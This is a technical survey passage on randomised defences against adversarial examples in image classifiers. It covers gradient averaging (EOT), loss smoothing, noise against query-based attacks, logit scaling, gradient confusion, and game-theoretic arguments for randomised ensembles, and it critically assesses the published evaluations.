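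The right-hand side requires only k ordinary gradient computations, each with a new draw of the noise. The attacker uses the result in PGD in place of the usual gradient, so each step takes k times as much computation.

An example with one pixel value shows how many draws this takes. Suppose its gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across draws. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the gradient's sign. If the gradient is normally distributed, one draw has the right sign with probability Φ(1/5), about 58%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging k draws reduces the standard deviation to 5/√k, so the probability becomes Φ(√k/5). This is 74% with 10 draws, 84% with 25 and 98% with 100.

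An attack that moves a pixel value in the harmful direction only 58% of the time can still move it far if the attack runs for long enough. With one random draw per step, the value drifts in that direction by an average of 0.16 of a step (58% minus 42%). Seven steps of 2 brightness levels would move it only about 2 levels. With a few hundred steps of 1 level and a budget of 8, it would settle on average more than 5 levels in the harmful direction, provided the average gradient stays the same. A short attack can therefore make a random model look robust when the attack only needed more steps.

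The number of possible draws does not matter much. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally "impossible", but an attacker does not need to try all 12,528, because a sample is enough. Their own attack went wrong because it used the same few patterns throughout and, according to Athalye and colleagues, overfitted to them. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so there is no fixed set to overfit. It cut the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031.

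To attack activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws per step. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode. The identity above strictly requires the probability of each draw to be the same for every image. In pruning, that probability depends on the activations and so on the image, which means the averaged gradient leaves out a term. The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

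To check that these attacks had not just benefited from lucky random draws, Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. This rule is strict, since an image with a 90% chance of fooling the model on each draw would meet it only 35% of the time. Accuracy still fell to 0.0% for resizing and padding. Pruning kept some accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031, but less than 10%.

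Some defences combine randomness with steps that have no usable gradient. Guo and colleagues, whose defence was also among the nine of 2018, dropped random pixels and reconstructed them, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean photographs. They thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker could not see the random choices, and their strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws, used BPDA for the missing gradients, and reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The patch method may do better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works, but its protection would then depend partly on secrecy.

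Bayesian neural networks had the same problem. In a published comment on the 2019 paper, Zimmermann adjusted the attack to account for the random weights and found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust than a network given ordinary adversarial training.

All of this assumes an attacker who can compute gradients. An attacker who can only send queries has to deal with the noise in other ways.

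### When averaging at one point is not enough

EOT gives an accurate slope at the current image, but that is of limited use if the loss surface is rough. On a hillside covered in small bumps, the slope underfoot leads up the nearest bump. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found such surfaces in several random defences and in two deterministic ones. Their remedy, which Tramèr and colleagues had already used on k-winners-take-all, is to average the slope over a neighbourhood. Before each step, the attack scatters m points around the current image with normal noise η and computes n gradients at each point, with different draws of the model:

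$$g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_j(x+\eta_i), y\big).$$

This approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. The spread of the points needs tuning, because points too close together do not smooth out the bumps, and distant points have little relevance to the image under attack. With 16 points and 16 draws at each point, one step takes 256 gradient computations.

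Eustratiadis and colleagues tested parametric noise injection and three defences that build on it. Learn2Perturb learns a separate noise level for each parameter. SE-SNN adds noise only near the output. Weight-covariance alignment, which the same group had proposed a year earlier, draws noise that is correlated across channels. They also tested k-winners-take-all, which is deterministic. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

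| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | 10 steps, smoothed | PGD, 100 steps | 100 steps, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing the attack lowered every figure, and so did running it for more steps. For Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN, going from 10 steps to 100 lowered the figures more than smoothing the 10-step attack did, and smoothing the 100-step attack lowered them only a little further. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained the random models, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those the models' designers claimed.

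It is less clear than they suggest how much of the effect on random models comes from smoothing. Against parametric noise injection, a ten-step attack left accuracy at 50.6% with neither technique, 49.1% with EOT alone, 48.7% with smoothing alone and 34.8% with both. They conclude that more EOT draws cannot replace smoothing. But EOT alone used 16 draws, and at most 32 in a further test, while the combined attack used 256 gradients per step. In the one-pixel example, 16 draws give the right sign 79% of the time, and 256 draws 99.9%. A fair comparison would have used 256 draws without smoothing. The evidence for smoothing is stronger for k-winners-take-all, which has no random draws to average.

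The smoothed attack left that defence with 30.7% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version almost to zero by averaging over 20,000 points instead of 16. The two teams tested different networks, but the gap is so wide that the other figures in the last column are probably also well above the true robust accuracy.

### Why learning to tolerate the noise removes the protection

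In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued that most random transformations of the input contain too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD, so the attacker may not need EOT. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a long attack averages over its own steps.

They also argue that training can remove the protection that randomness provides. A random transformation usually lowers clean accuracy because the network was not trained on transformed images, and the obvious remedy is to train it on them. If this training succeeds perfectly, the network's output is the same for every draw, f(t(x)) = f(x), for both clean and attacked images. The random model is then identical to the fixed model f, so the two have the same adversarial examples.

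In a made-up example of the approach to that limit, the right class for an image scores 1 point above the best wrong class, and an attacker can lower this margin by 1.5. Without randomness, the attack always succeeds. Adding a transformation that shifts the margin at random, with a standard deviation of 2, makes the model classify the attacked image correctly 40% of the time, but the clean image only 69% of the time. The designer then trains the model until the random shift has a standard deviation of only 0.25. Clean accuracy rises to almost 100%, and accuracy under attack drops to about 2%. The earlier 40% arose because the noise was large enough to sometimes reverse the attack's effect by chance.

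Real networks lie between these stages, since a model that tolerates a transformation on clean images may not tolerate it fully on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues, who studied transformed inputs, found that the defences became less effective as the models grew more tolerant. Designers of learned noise have run into a similar problem. All four random defences in the table include a term that rewards noise, because noise raises the training loss and training would otherwise tend to shrink the noise towards zero.

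The argument has a gap, however. The example kept the attacker's 1.5 points fixed, and training with noise might reduce those as well. If it does, the benefit belongs to the weights, and it would remain if the system stopped drawing random numbers. (Noise can also support a proved radius when a system votes over many noisy copies, but none of the defences here comes with such a proof.)

### Noise that stays in the training stage

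For a linear model it is possible to work out exactly what training noise does. Let the model predict w·x, let training minimise the squared error, and add independent noise η with standard deviation σ to every input. On average over the noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(w\cdot(x+\eta) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero, leaving the ordinary error plus a penalty on large weights. Training therefore produces a less sensitive model, which stays less sensitive when the noise is removed.

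The penalty is poorly suited to defending against an adversary, though, because it reflects the typical random shift in the score rather than the worst one. In the cat-and-dog classifier, σ would have to be about 1.7 for the noise to shift the score as much as an attack at 8/255, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1. This helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained almost nothing by training with noise. Deep networks are not linear, and noise inside them may help more, but any such gain has to be confirmed by testing.

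*Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) proposes an unusual defence that makes a clean test case because it has noise in training but none at prediction. The method trains networks on a graphics processor run at about 0.8 volts instead of 1.03. At the lower voltage, some transistors switch too slowly and the chip makes arithmetic errors. Nearly all the errors fell in the least significant digits, so they changed results only slightly. The finished network runs at normal voltage and always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker has no randomness to average out.

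They trained three small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. The networks trained at low voltage kept more accuracy in every comparison, and power use fell by 34% to 39%. The accuracy gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. They also raised the attack budget until accuracy came close to zero, as it should if the attack works.

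The energy saving is easy to believe, but the robustness gain is much less so, and Omidi and colleagues seem right to describe the work as a first step. They present the accuracies only as curves and tested only against PGD, without using AutoAttack or trying to design a stronger attack. Training is already very random because each update uses a small random batch of images, and it is hard to see why errors in the last few digits should matter on top of that. They started each pair of runs from the same random seed, but after the first error the two runs drift apart, much as runs with different seeds do. Repeating each comparison over many seeds would show whether voltage makes a difference beyond this ordinary variation.

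### Two recent defences at prediction time

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, borrow an idea from signal processing, where adding noise to a coarse signal and averaging can recover fine detail. Their system makes copies of the image shifted by a few pixels, runs each copy through most of the network, realigns the resulting features, and averages them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 copies. Despite the name, the main version is not random, because it uses every shift in the range. An attacker can differentiate through all 49 copies and get the exact gradient.

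Averaging should cancel most of a perturbation's effect if the perturbation affects each copy differently. If the effects on 49 copies were uncorrelated and equally large, the average would be √49 = 7 times smaller. Lao and colleagues measured correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer, in a vision transformer under an attack that knew about the shifts. For a correlation ρ, the average shrinks to √((1 + 48ρ)/49) of the original size. By this estimate, averaging should reduce the effect at the last layer, where ρ is 0.36, to about 0.61 of its original size, compared with 0.14 if the effects were uncorrelated.

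An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 46.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. With the defence, it kept 55.2% when the attack ignored the shifts and 52.4% when the attack used them. So about 6 of the 9 points gained remained under an attack designed for the defence, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain is modest and believable, but the evidence is incomplete. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 49.8%, but Lao and colleagues give no corresponding result for an attacker who knows about the shifts. They also don't label the paper's most dramatic result as adaptive, a rise from 0.03% to 65.4% on a network without adversarial training.

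Lao and colleagues also count the computing resources an attack needs as a form of protection. The informed attack needed 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one ImageNet-sized picture, up from about 0.35, and they call this impractical on standard hardware. But the card that Omidi and colleagues used, a consumer model from 2020, has 24 gigabytes. The attacker can also avoid most of the memory use by computing the averaged features first and then passing the gradient back through the copies one at a time. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that making attacks slower does not make a defence more robust, and the same surely applies to memory.

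In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) use oscillatory predictive learning to train a network of small oscillators. Each oscillator is a point that rotates around a circle and is pulled towards its neighbours, and the network draws the starting positions at random for every prediction. They first train the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then train it to classify, and never show it an adversarial example. They report 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 86.8% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model in their comparison reaches 75.3% and needed hundreds of times more computation to train.

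Habibi and colleagues tested their defence more carefully than most designers do. Their main figure comes from AutoAttack's variant for random models, and they also ran PGD with restarts, Square Attack and a transfer attack. Square Attack was less effective than the gradient attacks, as expected, but adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.6%, six points below the white-box result. The white-box attack must therefore be missing some adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their figure, and their own transfer attack already does. If an image counted as robust only when it survived both attacks, accuracy would be between roughly 60% and 71%, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap.

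Other results are equally hard to reconcile with a robust design. Moving the oscillators from a circle to a sphere in four dimensions raised clean accuracy to 92.1% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the circle leaves features too little freedom to align with an attack. The circle may also hide the gradient, while the larger space does not. Two entries with identical settings in their list of trial runs have robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1%, and they do not explain the difference.

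The random starting positions seem to contribute nothing. With fixed starting positions and slightly different training settings, the network scored 76.8%, practically the same as the random version. This makes the claim easier to check, because evaluators could run the full AutoAttack, smoothed attacks and hand-made attacks on the fixed network without averaging over random draws.

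## Random defences against attackers who can only send queries

An attacker with a copy of a model can easily average over its random draws, but one who can only query it over the internet sees just its answers, may have to pay for each one, and risks detection by sending thousands of nearly identical images. Noise that hardly slows a white-box attack could therefore be a real obstacle to a query-only attack.

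### Estimating a slope from two answers

Suppose the service returns a score for every class. The attacker tracks the margin f(x), which is the right class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and succeeds once the margin falls below zero. To find a way down, the attacker picks a random direction u, moves a small distance μ along it, and compares the two answers:

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u .$$

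One such estimate gives the slope in a single direction out of thousands. Averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD. The NES attack works this way. Random searches such as Square Attack don't estimate a gradient and instead keep a change only if it reduces the margin. Both kinds of attack rely on the difference between two answers, which is small because the step is small.

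Suppose the true answers to two queries differ by 0.001, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every answer. The difference between the two noisy answers then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. That is fourteen times the true difference, so one pair of queries gives the right sign only 53% of the time. Averaging n pairs divides the noise by √n, so the attacker needs 200 pairs to reduce the noise to the size of the true difference. A comparison that took two queries without noise now takes 400, and still gives the right sign only 84% of the time.

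An attacker who takes a larger step needs fewer pairs. If the step is ten times as long and the slope stays the same, the true difference becomes 0.01 and two pairs are enough. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's step.

This ratio is central to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which proposes adding normally distributed noise of size ν to each incoming image. The paper derives an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, which grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, noise as large as the attacker's step μ raises this limit about sixfold, and noise twice that size raises it about fifteenfold. The limit proves that this many queries are enough, but an attack might still succeed with fewer.

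Earlier that year, Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had reported that adding even a little noise to the input neutralises most query attacks while barely reducing accuracy. Qin and colleagues thought such results overestimated the protection that small noise provides. When the noise and the attacker's step were both 0.01, NES almost never failed. Attackers cannot enlarge their steps indefinitely, though, because a slope measured over a longer distance is a less reliable estimate of the slope at the image itself. Raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES on ImageNet from 5% to 23%.

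The defender wants large noise, but this lowers accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the network on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. As with noise used against white-box attacks, this training may cancel some of the protection.

### Noise in the features and in the final scores

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that adds noise to a network's hidden layers and needs no retraining. In the paper's analysis, the attacker's chance of misreading a comparison depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's step, and on how sensitive the margin is to the hidden features compared with the image. In a linear model, if the noise typically shifts the comparison by as much as the step does, the attacker misreads one comparison in four. With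 more noise, the rate approaches but cannot exceed one in two. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the relative sensitivity of the hidden features rose after a single step towards an adversarial example, so the defence may get stronger as the attack proceeds.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise averages out, so that the noisy model's mean output equals the original model's output. Every adversarial example for the original model is then still one for the noisy model on average, and an attacker who averages enough answers recovers the original model's scores. The defence therefore only increases the number of queries needed to find adversarial examples.

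*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) disguises the network's final scores without changing the network. For each query, the system multiplies all the logits (the raw scores that go into the softmax) by one random positive number m. With two classes at 60% and 40%, m = 0.5 changes the reported confidences to 55% and 45%, and m = 10 changes them to 98% and 2%. The order of the classes never changes, so clean accuracy is unaffected, but honest users get less reliable confidence scores.

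Dashtbani and colleagues tested this defence alongside the two earlier ones, using Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 12.75/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every image after 115 queries on average. The table shows how often it succeeded against each defence when the attacker used one answer per step and when the attacker averaged several answers to the same query.

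| Defence | One answer | Average of 10 | Average of 25 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, size 0.01 | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, size 0.02 | 79.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise | 70.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

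Attackers who averaged 25 answers at each step nearly cancelled the protection that input noise provided. When the noise was 0.01, they needed 1,264 queries on average, about eleven times as many as against the undefended network, and those extra queries are most of what the defence provides. Averaging 100 answers was less effective in several cases, probably because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 steps.

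Small differences in this table mean little. The columns come from different samples of images, and the jump between 10 and 25 answers for the widest logit scaling is hard to explain. In another of their experiments, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Square Attack beat the same version of logit scaling 53.0% of the time, not 43.1%, and that gap is too wide to be sampling error.

An attack that averages repeated answers can beat logit scaling on up to three-quarters of the images within 10,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that logit scaling gives real robustness and does not just delay the attacker, because raising the limit from 5,000 queries to 10,000 increased the attacker's success by only about two points. But the attack in that test did not average, so the plateau shows that the attack had stopped making progress. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated answers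 could remove the randomness.

An attacker who sees all the scores may be able to cancel the random multiplier m without averaging. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the gap between first and second place is half the gap between first and third. Multiplying the logits by 7 gives 35, 21 and 7, and the ratio is still one half. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so an attack can minimise it instead of the margin. AutoAttack already includes a loss that is unaffected by rescaling, for much the same reason. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can take logarithms first, but a multiplier near 1,000 will often make the probabilities round to 0 and 1, which destroys the information. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, but they do not report testing a loss of this kind.

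### A consistent bias that averaging cannot remove

Averaging removes noise, so *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed distortion that always gives the same answer for the same image. For each query, the system works out how the class scores respond to changes in the image, then solves for altered probabilities whose margin slopes in a different direction from the true one. It does this without changing the top label, and it limits the total change to the probabilities. Predictions take about 15% longer.

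With a limit of 1,000 queries, Square Attack at 12.75/255 succeeded on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images when the model had no defence. Gradient confusion cut this to 30.7%, logit scaling to 47.3% and input noise to 80.5%. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, gradient confusion cut the success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%.

Javeri and colleagues also tried averaging ten answers on the transformer, and the attack succeeded 24.0% of the time. This is weak evidence about the defence, because the ten answers are identical and averaging them uses up queries without adding information.

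Javeri and colleagues' second adaptive test is more relevant. It uses an attack with which Dashtbani and colleagues beat another deterministic defence, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2022. That defence bends the reported margin into a wave, so that it slopes the wrong way in places. The attack reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for several steps, which raised the success rate against that defence on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%. Against gradient confusion on the transformer, it succeeded 30.1% of the time. Javeri and colleagues do not state which norm they used. If it was ℓ∞, the attack did worse than plain Square Attack, which suggests that it was poorly suited to gradient confusion.

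There is another reason to expect a better attack. On CIFAR-10, the direction that gradient confusion exposed was on average 25° to 28° away from the true one. A small step in a direction 28° off still lowers the margin 88% as much as a step in the best direction, so the misdirection can hardly explain such a large drop in success. Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 also took 11 queries on average, so most of them must have succeeded almost at once, while the other attacks still had not succeeded after 1,000 queries. The failed searches seem to have got stuck, and a different search method might avoid this. Javeri and colleagues say that their angle measurements do not establish the cause.

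Both 2026 papers come from the same group at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, so the comparisons still need an independent check.

### Attackers who need only the label, or no answers at all

Some attacks use only the model's final label. The attacker starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and looks for the direction from the original image in which the class boundary is closest. The attacker finds the boundary along a given direction by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes.

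Logit scaling and gradient confusion never change the label, so they don't protect against label-only attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues say this too, and point out that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks can need only dozens. That is still within the 10,000 queries they allowed their own attackers.

Noise in the image or the features interferes with the binary search because labels near the boundary flip at random. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If one label comes up 60% of the time, a majority of 101 answers will identify it about 98% of the time. This takes many more queries, but only points near the boundary need so many repeats.

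A transfer attack avoids the noise because the attacker prepares the image on a substitute model and does not need to estimate a slope from the target's answers. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such attacks from their study for that reason, but they assume that all the original model's adversarial examples still fool the randomised model, which implies that a good substitute would work.

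Sometimes an attacker can use an exact copy of the target as the substitute. The ImageNet tests of both logit scaling and gradient confusion targeted standard networks whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who recognised such a network could run PGD on a copy and find the perturbation without any queries. These defences therefore make sense only for a private model, preferably one that is already robust. Qin and colleagues report that adding their noise to an adversarially trained model raised its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1 points.

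### Asking again until the model errs

Randomness can also help the attacker. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter needs only one wrong answer, and a random model may give one if the attacker submits the same image often enough. If each answer is right with probability 0.95, the chance that 50 independent answers are all right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The attacker does not need gradients or scores.

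Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compare a randomised model with one that resets its random seed before every prediction. The fixed-seed model uses the same random numbers each time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query. It is at least as safe on average, but not on every input, though they write as though it were. Take 100 inputs, each with a 95% chance of a right answer. If the attacker queries each input 50 times, the fixed-seed model will get about 95 of them right every time, while the random model will get only about 8 right all 50 times. But on the five or so inputs that the fixed-seed model gets wrong, it is wrong every time, and the random model does better.

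They measured the effect on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided the results into groups, and counted each group's vote as one answer. The random version lost accuracy as the number of attempts rose, while the fixed-seed version stayed level. This was true even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original defence. Using more copies per vote reduces the variation between answers but does not eliminate it.

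The comparison assumes that the attacker resubmits the same input. A persistent attacker could also vary the image, and a fixed seed does not guarantee protection against that. The problem does not affect every random defence, and logit scaling is immune because its labels never change.

### What happens when the seed is fixed

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness contributes little even against white-box attacks. They made fixed-seed versions of three defences, attacked the original and fixed-seed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10, and concluded that randomness was not the source of the robustness.

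Their results for the first two support this. With smoothing, the random and fixed-seed versions had practically the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five noisy copies. The second defence adds noise to an image, then adjusts it step by step to look more typical according to an energy-based model, a network that also scores how well an input fits its training data. Its two versions were almost indistinguishable at all four perturbation sizes they plotted.

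The third defence adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fully random noise, 67% with one fixed seed, and 83% when it alternated between two seeds. Three seeds were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues stress that the fixed-seed version kept 76% of the original robustness, and infer that most of the protection comes from the denoising. But fixing the seed raised the error rate under attack from 12% to 33%, so these figures do not support their broader claim that making a defence deterministic leaves its robustness intact.

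The results for two and three seeds suggest that the attack was weak. Three noise patterns contain very little randomness, and an attacker who knows them can average their gradients. If accuracy still returns to 88%, the attack was probably optimised against one pattern and then tested on another. Lucas and colleagues do not describe averaging over draws in this test. The 88% is therefore probably too high, and 67% is a better guide, though it is also only an upper bound. On this reading, the experiment is good evidence for their advice to publish and test a deterministic version of every random defence.

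With a fixed seed, the proof behind smoothing's certified radius no longer holds once the attacker knows the noise. But fixing the seed lets evaluators use black-box attacks to check for gradient masking again, because noise no longer weakens those attacks.

Lucas and colleagues add a brute-force check for deterministic models. They test a grid of points on a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of possible images, then see whether PGD finds the same errors within that slice. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any of their methods found. On k-winners-take-all, the deterministic defence with jumpy gradients, it found 86% and the grid found 95%. The check can reveal that a gradient attack is failing, but it cannot show that a model is robust, because the slices cover almost none of the full space.

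## Choosing at random among several models

The random defences described so far disturb a single network. A randomised ensemble keeps several trained models f₁, …, f_M and draws one for each prediction, choosing model i with probability αᵢ. An ordinary ensemble runs all its models on every input and takes a vote or averages their scores, so it always gives the same answer to the same image. With five models, a vote takes five times as much computation as a draw, which runs only one model. Even when most of the other models disagree with model i, it still determines the randomised ensemble's answer a fraction αᵢ of the time, whereas it would have no effect on the result of a vote.

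Any benefit depends on the order of play. The attacker knows every model and every probability, but has to fix the altered image before the system draws a model. The ensemble's robust accuracy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}\right],$$

where **1**{·} is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One δ has to serve against the whole sum. An attacker who saw the draw first could use a different δ for each model, and the ensemble would be exactly as robust as its members are on average. The formula gives an expected accuracy, so it ignores the advantage of an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

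### When no single change fools every model

Suppose a system chooses between two models at random, with equal probability, and both classify an image correctly. Suppose also that one permitted change to the image fools the first model and a different one fools the second, so either model alone has a robust accuracy of zero on this image. If no single change fools both, the attacker has to target one model, and the system uses the other model half of the time, so the expected accuracy is one half. If some change fools both, the expected accuracy is zero and choosing at random doesn't help. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so attackers can expect to find such a change for many images.

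Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, name the favourable situation after matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Their "matching penny gap" for an image is the total probability of the models that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest total probability of models that a single change can fool together. In the two-model example, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. They prove that the ensemble's robust accuracy equals the average robust accuracy of its members plus the average gap over images.

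The gap is never negative, so a random draw is never worse than the average member. A draw beats the best member only if the gap exceeds that member's lead over the average. Models whose decision boundaries run parallel have no gap, because a change that crosses the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one. At the opposite extreme, an image lies at the centre of a circle whose radius is the attacker's budget, and for every direction there is a linear model whose boundary just touches the circle. The attacker can fool any one of these models by moving the image to the point where that model's boundary touches the circle, but can never fool two at once. Each model therefore has a robust accuracy of zero, while a random draw from all of them is right with probability 1.

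Under attack, a majority vote among several models can be more or less accurate than one model drawn at random. Suppose there are three equally likely models and the attacker can fool any one of them, but no two together. A random draw is then right two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote is always right. If the attacker can fool two together but not all three, the draw is right one-third of the time and the vote is always wrong.

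### The game-theoretic case for randomness

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a change for every input. In a pure Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Pinot and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium exists if the game penalises the attacker, either for each input changed or for how far the inputs are moved.

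An attacker who is penalised for changing inputs will alter only those close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. If a classifier separates cats from dogs, the attacker will push all the cats near the boundary across it, leaving only dogs in a strip on the cat side. The defender's best response is to relabel that strip "dog". The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes it, and the cycle continues without reaching an equilibrium. Without a penalty, the attacker may as well move every input as far as possible, and an equilibrium can exist.

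Their second theorem is that for every deterministic classifier, some mixture does better against this attacker. The mixture combines the original classifier with the best reply to the attack on it, because an attack that works on one should fail on the other. The proof assumes two classes, inputs that could in principle belong to either class, and an attacker who does not randomise. The best reply is an ideal classifier that a real network can only approximate. The theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement, so it could be tiny.

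*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both sides randomise. In its worked example, the inputs are points on a line. Half belong to the class "minus" and sit at 0. The other half belong to "plus" and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers "plus" only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. The attacker can make either classifier wrong every time by moving the inputs at 0 to the side where that classifier answers "plus" and the outer inputs to 0. Drawing between the two with equal probability classifies half of the inputs at 0 correctly on average, which raises accuracy from 0% to 25%.

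If the attacker always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender could use only the first classifier, which answers correctly there, and get 50%. The attacker should therefore toss a coin for each input. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone. Meunier and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria between randomised strategies always exist under mild conditions. They also show that once the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, some deterministic attack is as good as any random one, so Pinot and colleagues gave up little by assuming a deterministic attacker.

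Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then prove that, with two classes, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust, which seems to contradict the results above. The counterpart predicts "plus" whenever the random classifier's probability of predicting "plus" exceeds some threshold. For a randomised ensemble, robust accuracy equals a weighted average of the robust accuracies of these threshold rules, so the best rule is at least as robust as the ensemble.

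The example on the line has two such rules. The first outputs "plus" if either classifier does, and its robust accuracy is 0%. The second outputs "plus" only if both classifiers do. This never happens because the two regions don't overlap, so the rule gets the "minus" half of the inputs right whatever the attacker does. Its robust accuracy is 50%, twice the random draw's 25%, which is the average of the two rules' accuracies.

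The results are compatible because they allow the defender different choices. A defender limited to the two original classifiers should choose between them at random, but one who may combine them in any way doesn't need to, at least with two classes. Since anyone who has trained several networks can also build a weighted vote from them, the main argument for choosing at random in the two-class case is that it saves computation.

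The penalty explains why the theorem of Pinot and colleagues can still hold. Suppose an attacker scores 1 for each error and loses 0.1 for each image changed. A change that always works scores 0.9. A change that works half of the time scores 0.4 on average, so two of them score 0.8, although they cause as many errors on average as one change that always works. Randomness therefore lowers the attacker's score for the same number of errors, but standard robustness tests do not apply this penalty.

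The threshold argument also fails with three or more classes. For example, an attacker might be able to turn any two of three pictures (a cat, a dog and a frog) into the same image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give one answer for each shared image, so it can protect at most one of the three pictures, for a robust accuracy of 33%. A random classifier that chooses evenly between the two possible answers gets 50%. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several data distributions where randomness substantially reduces the lowest achievable error, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for randomness to help at all.

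This may not matter much for photographs. The cat, dog and frog example needs a perturbation budget large enough to make pictures of different things identical, and the usual budgets are meant to be too small for that. If they are, an ideal deterministic classifier would be perfectly robust, so any practical benefit of choosing a model at random has to come from the limitations of the networks people can train.

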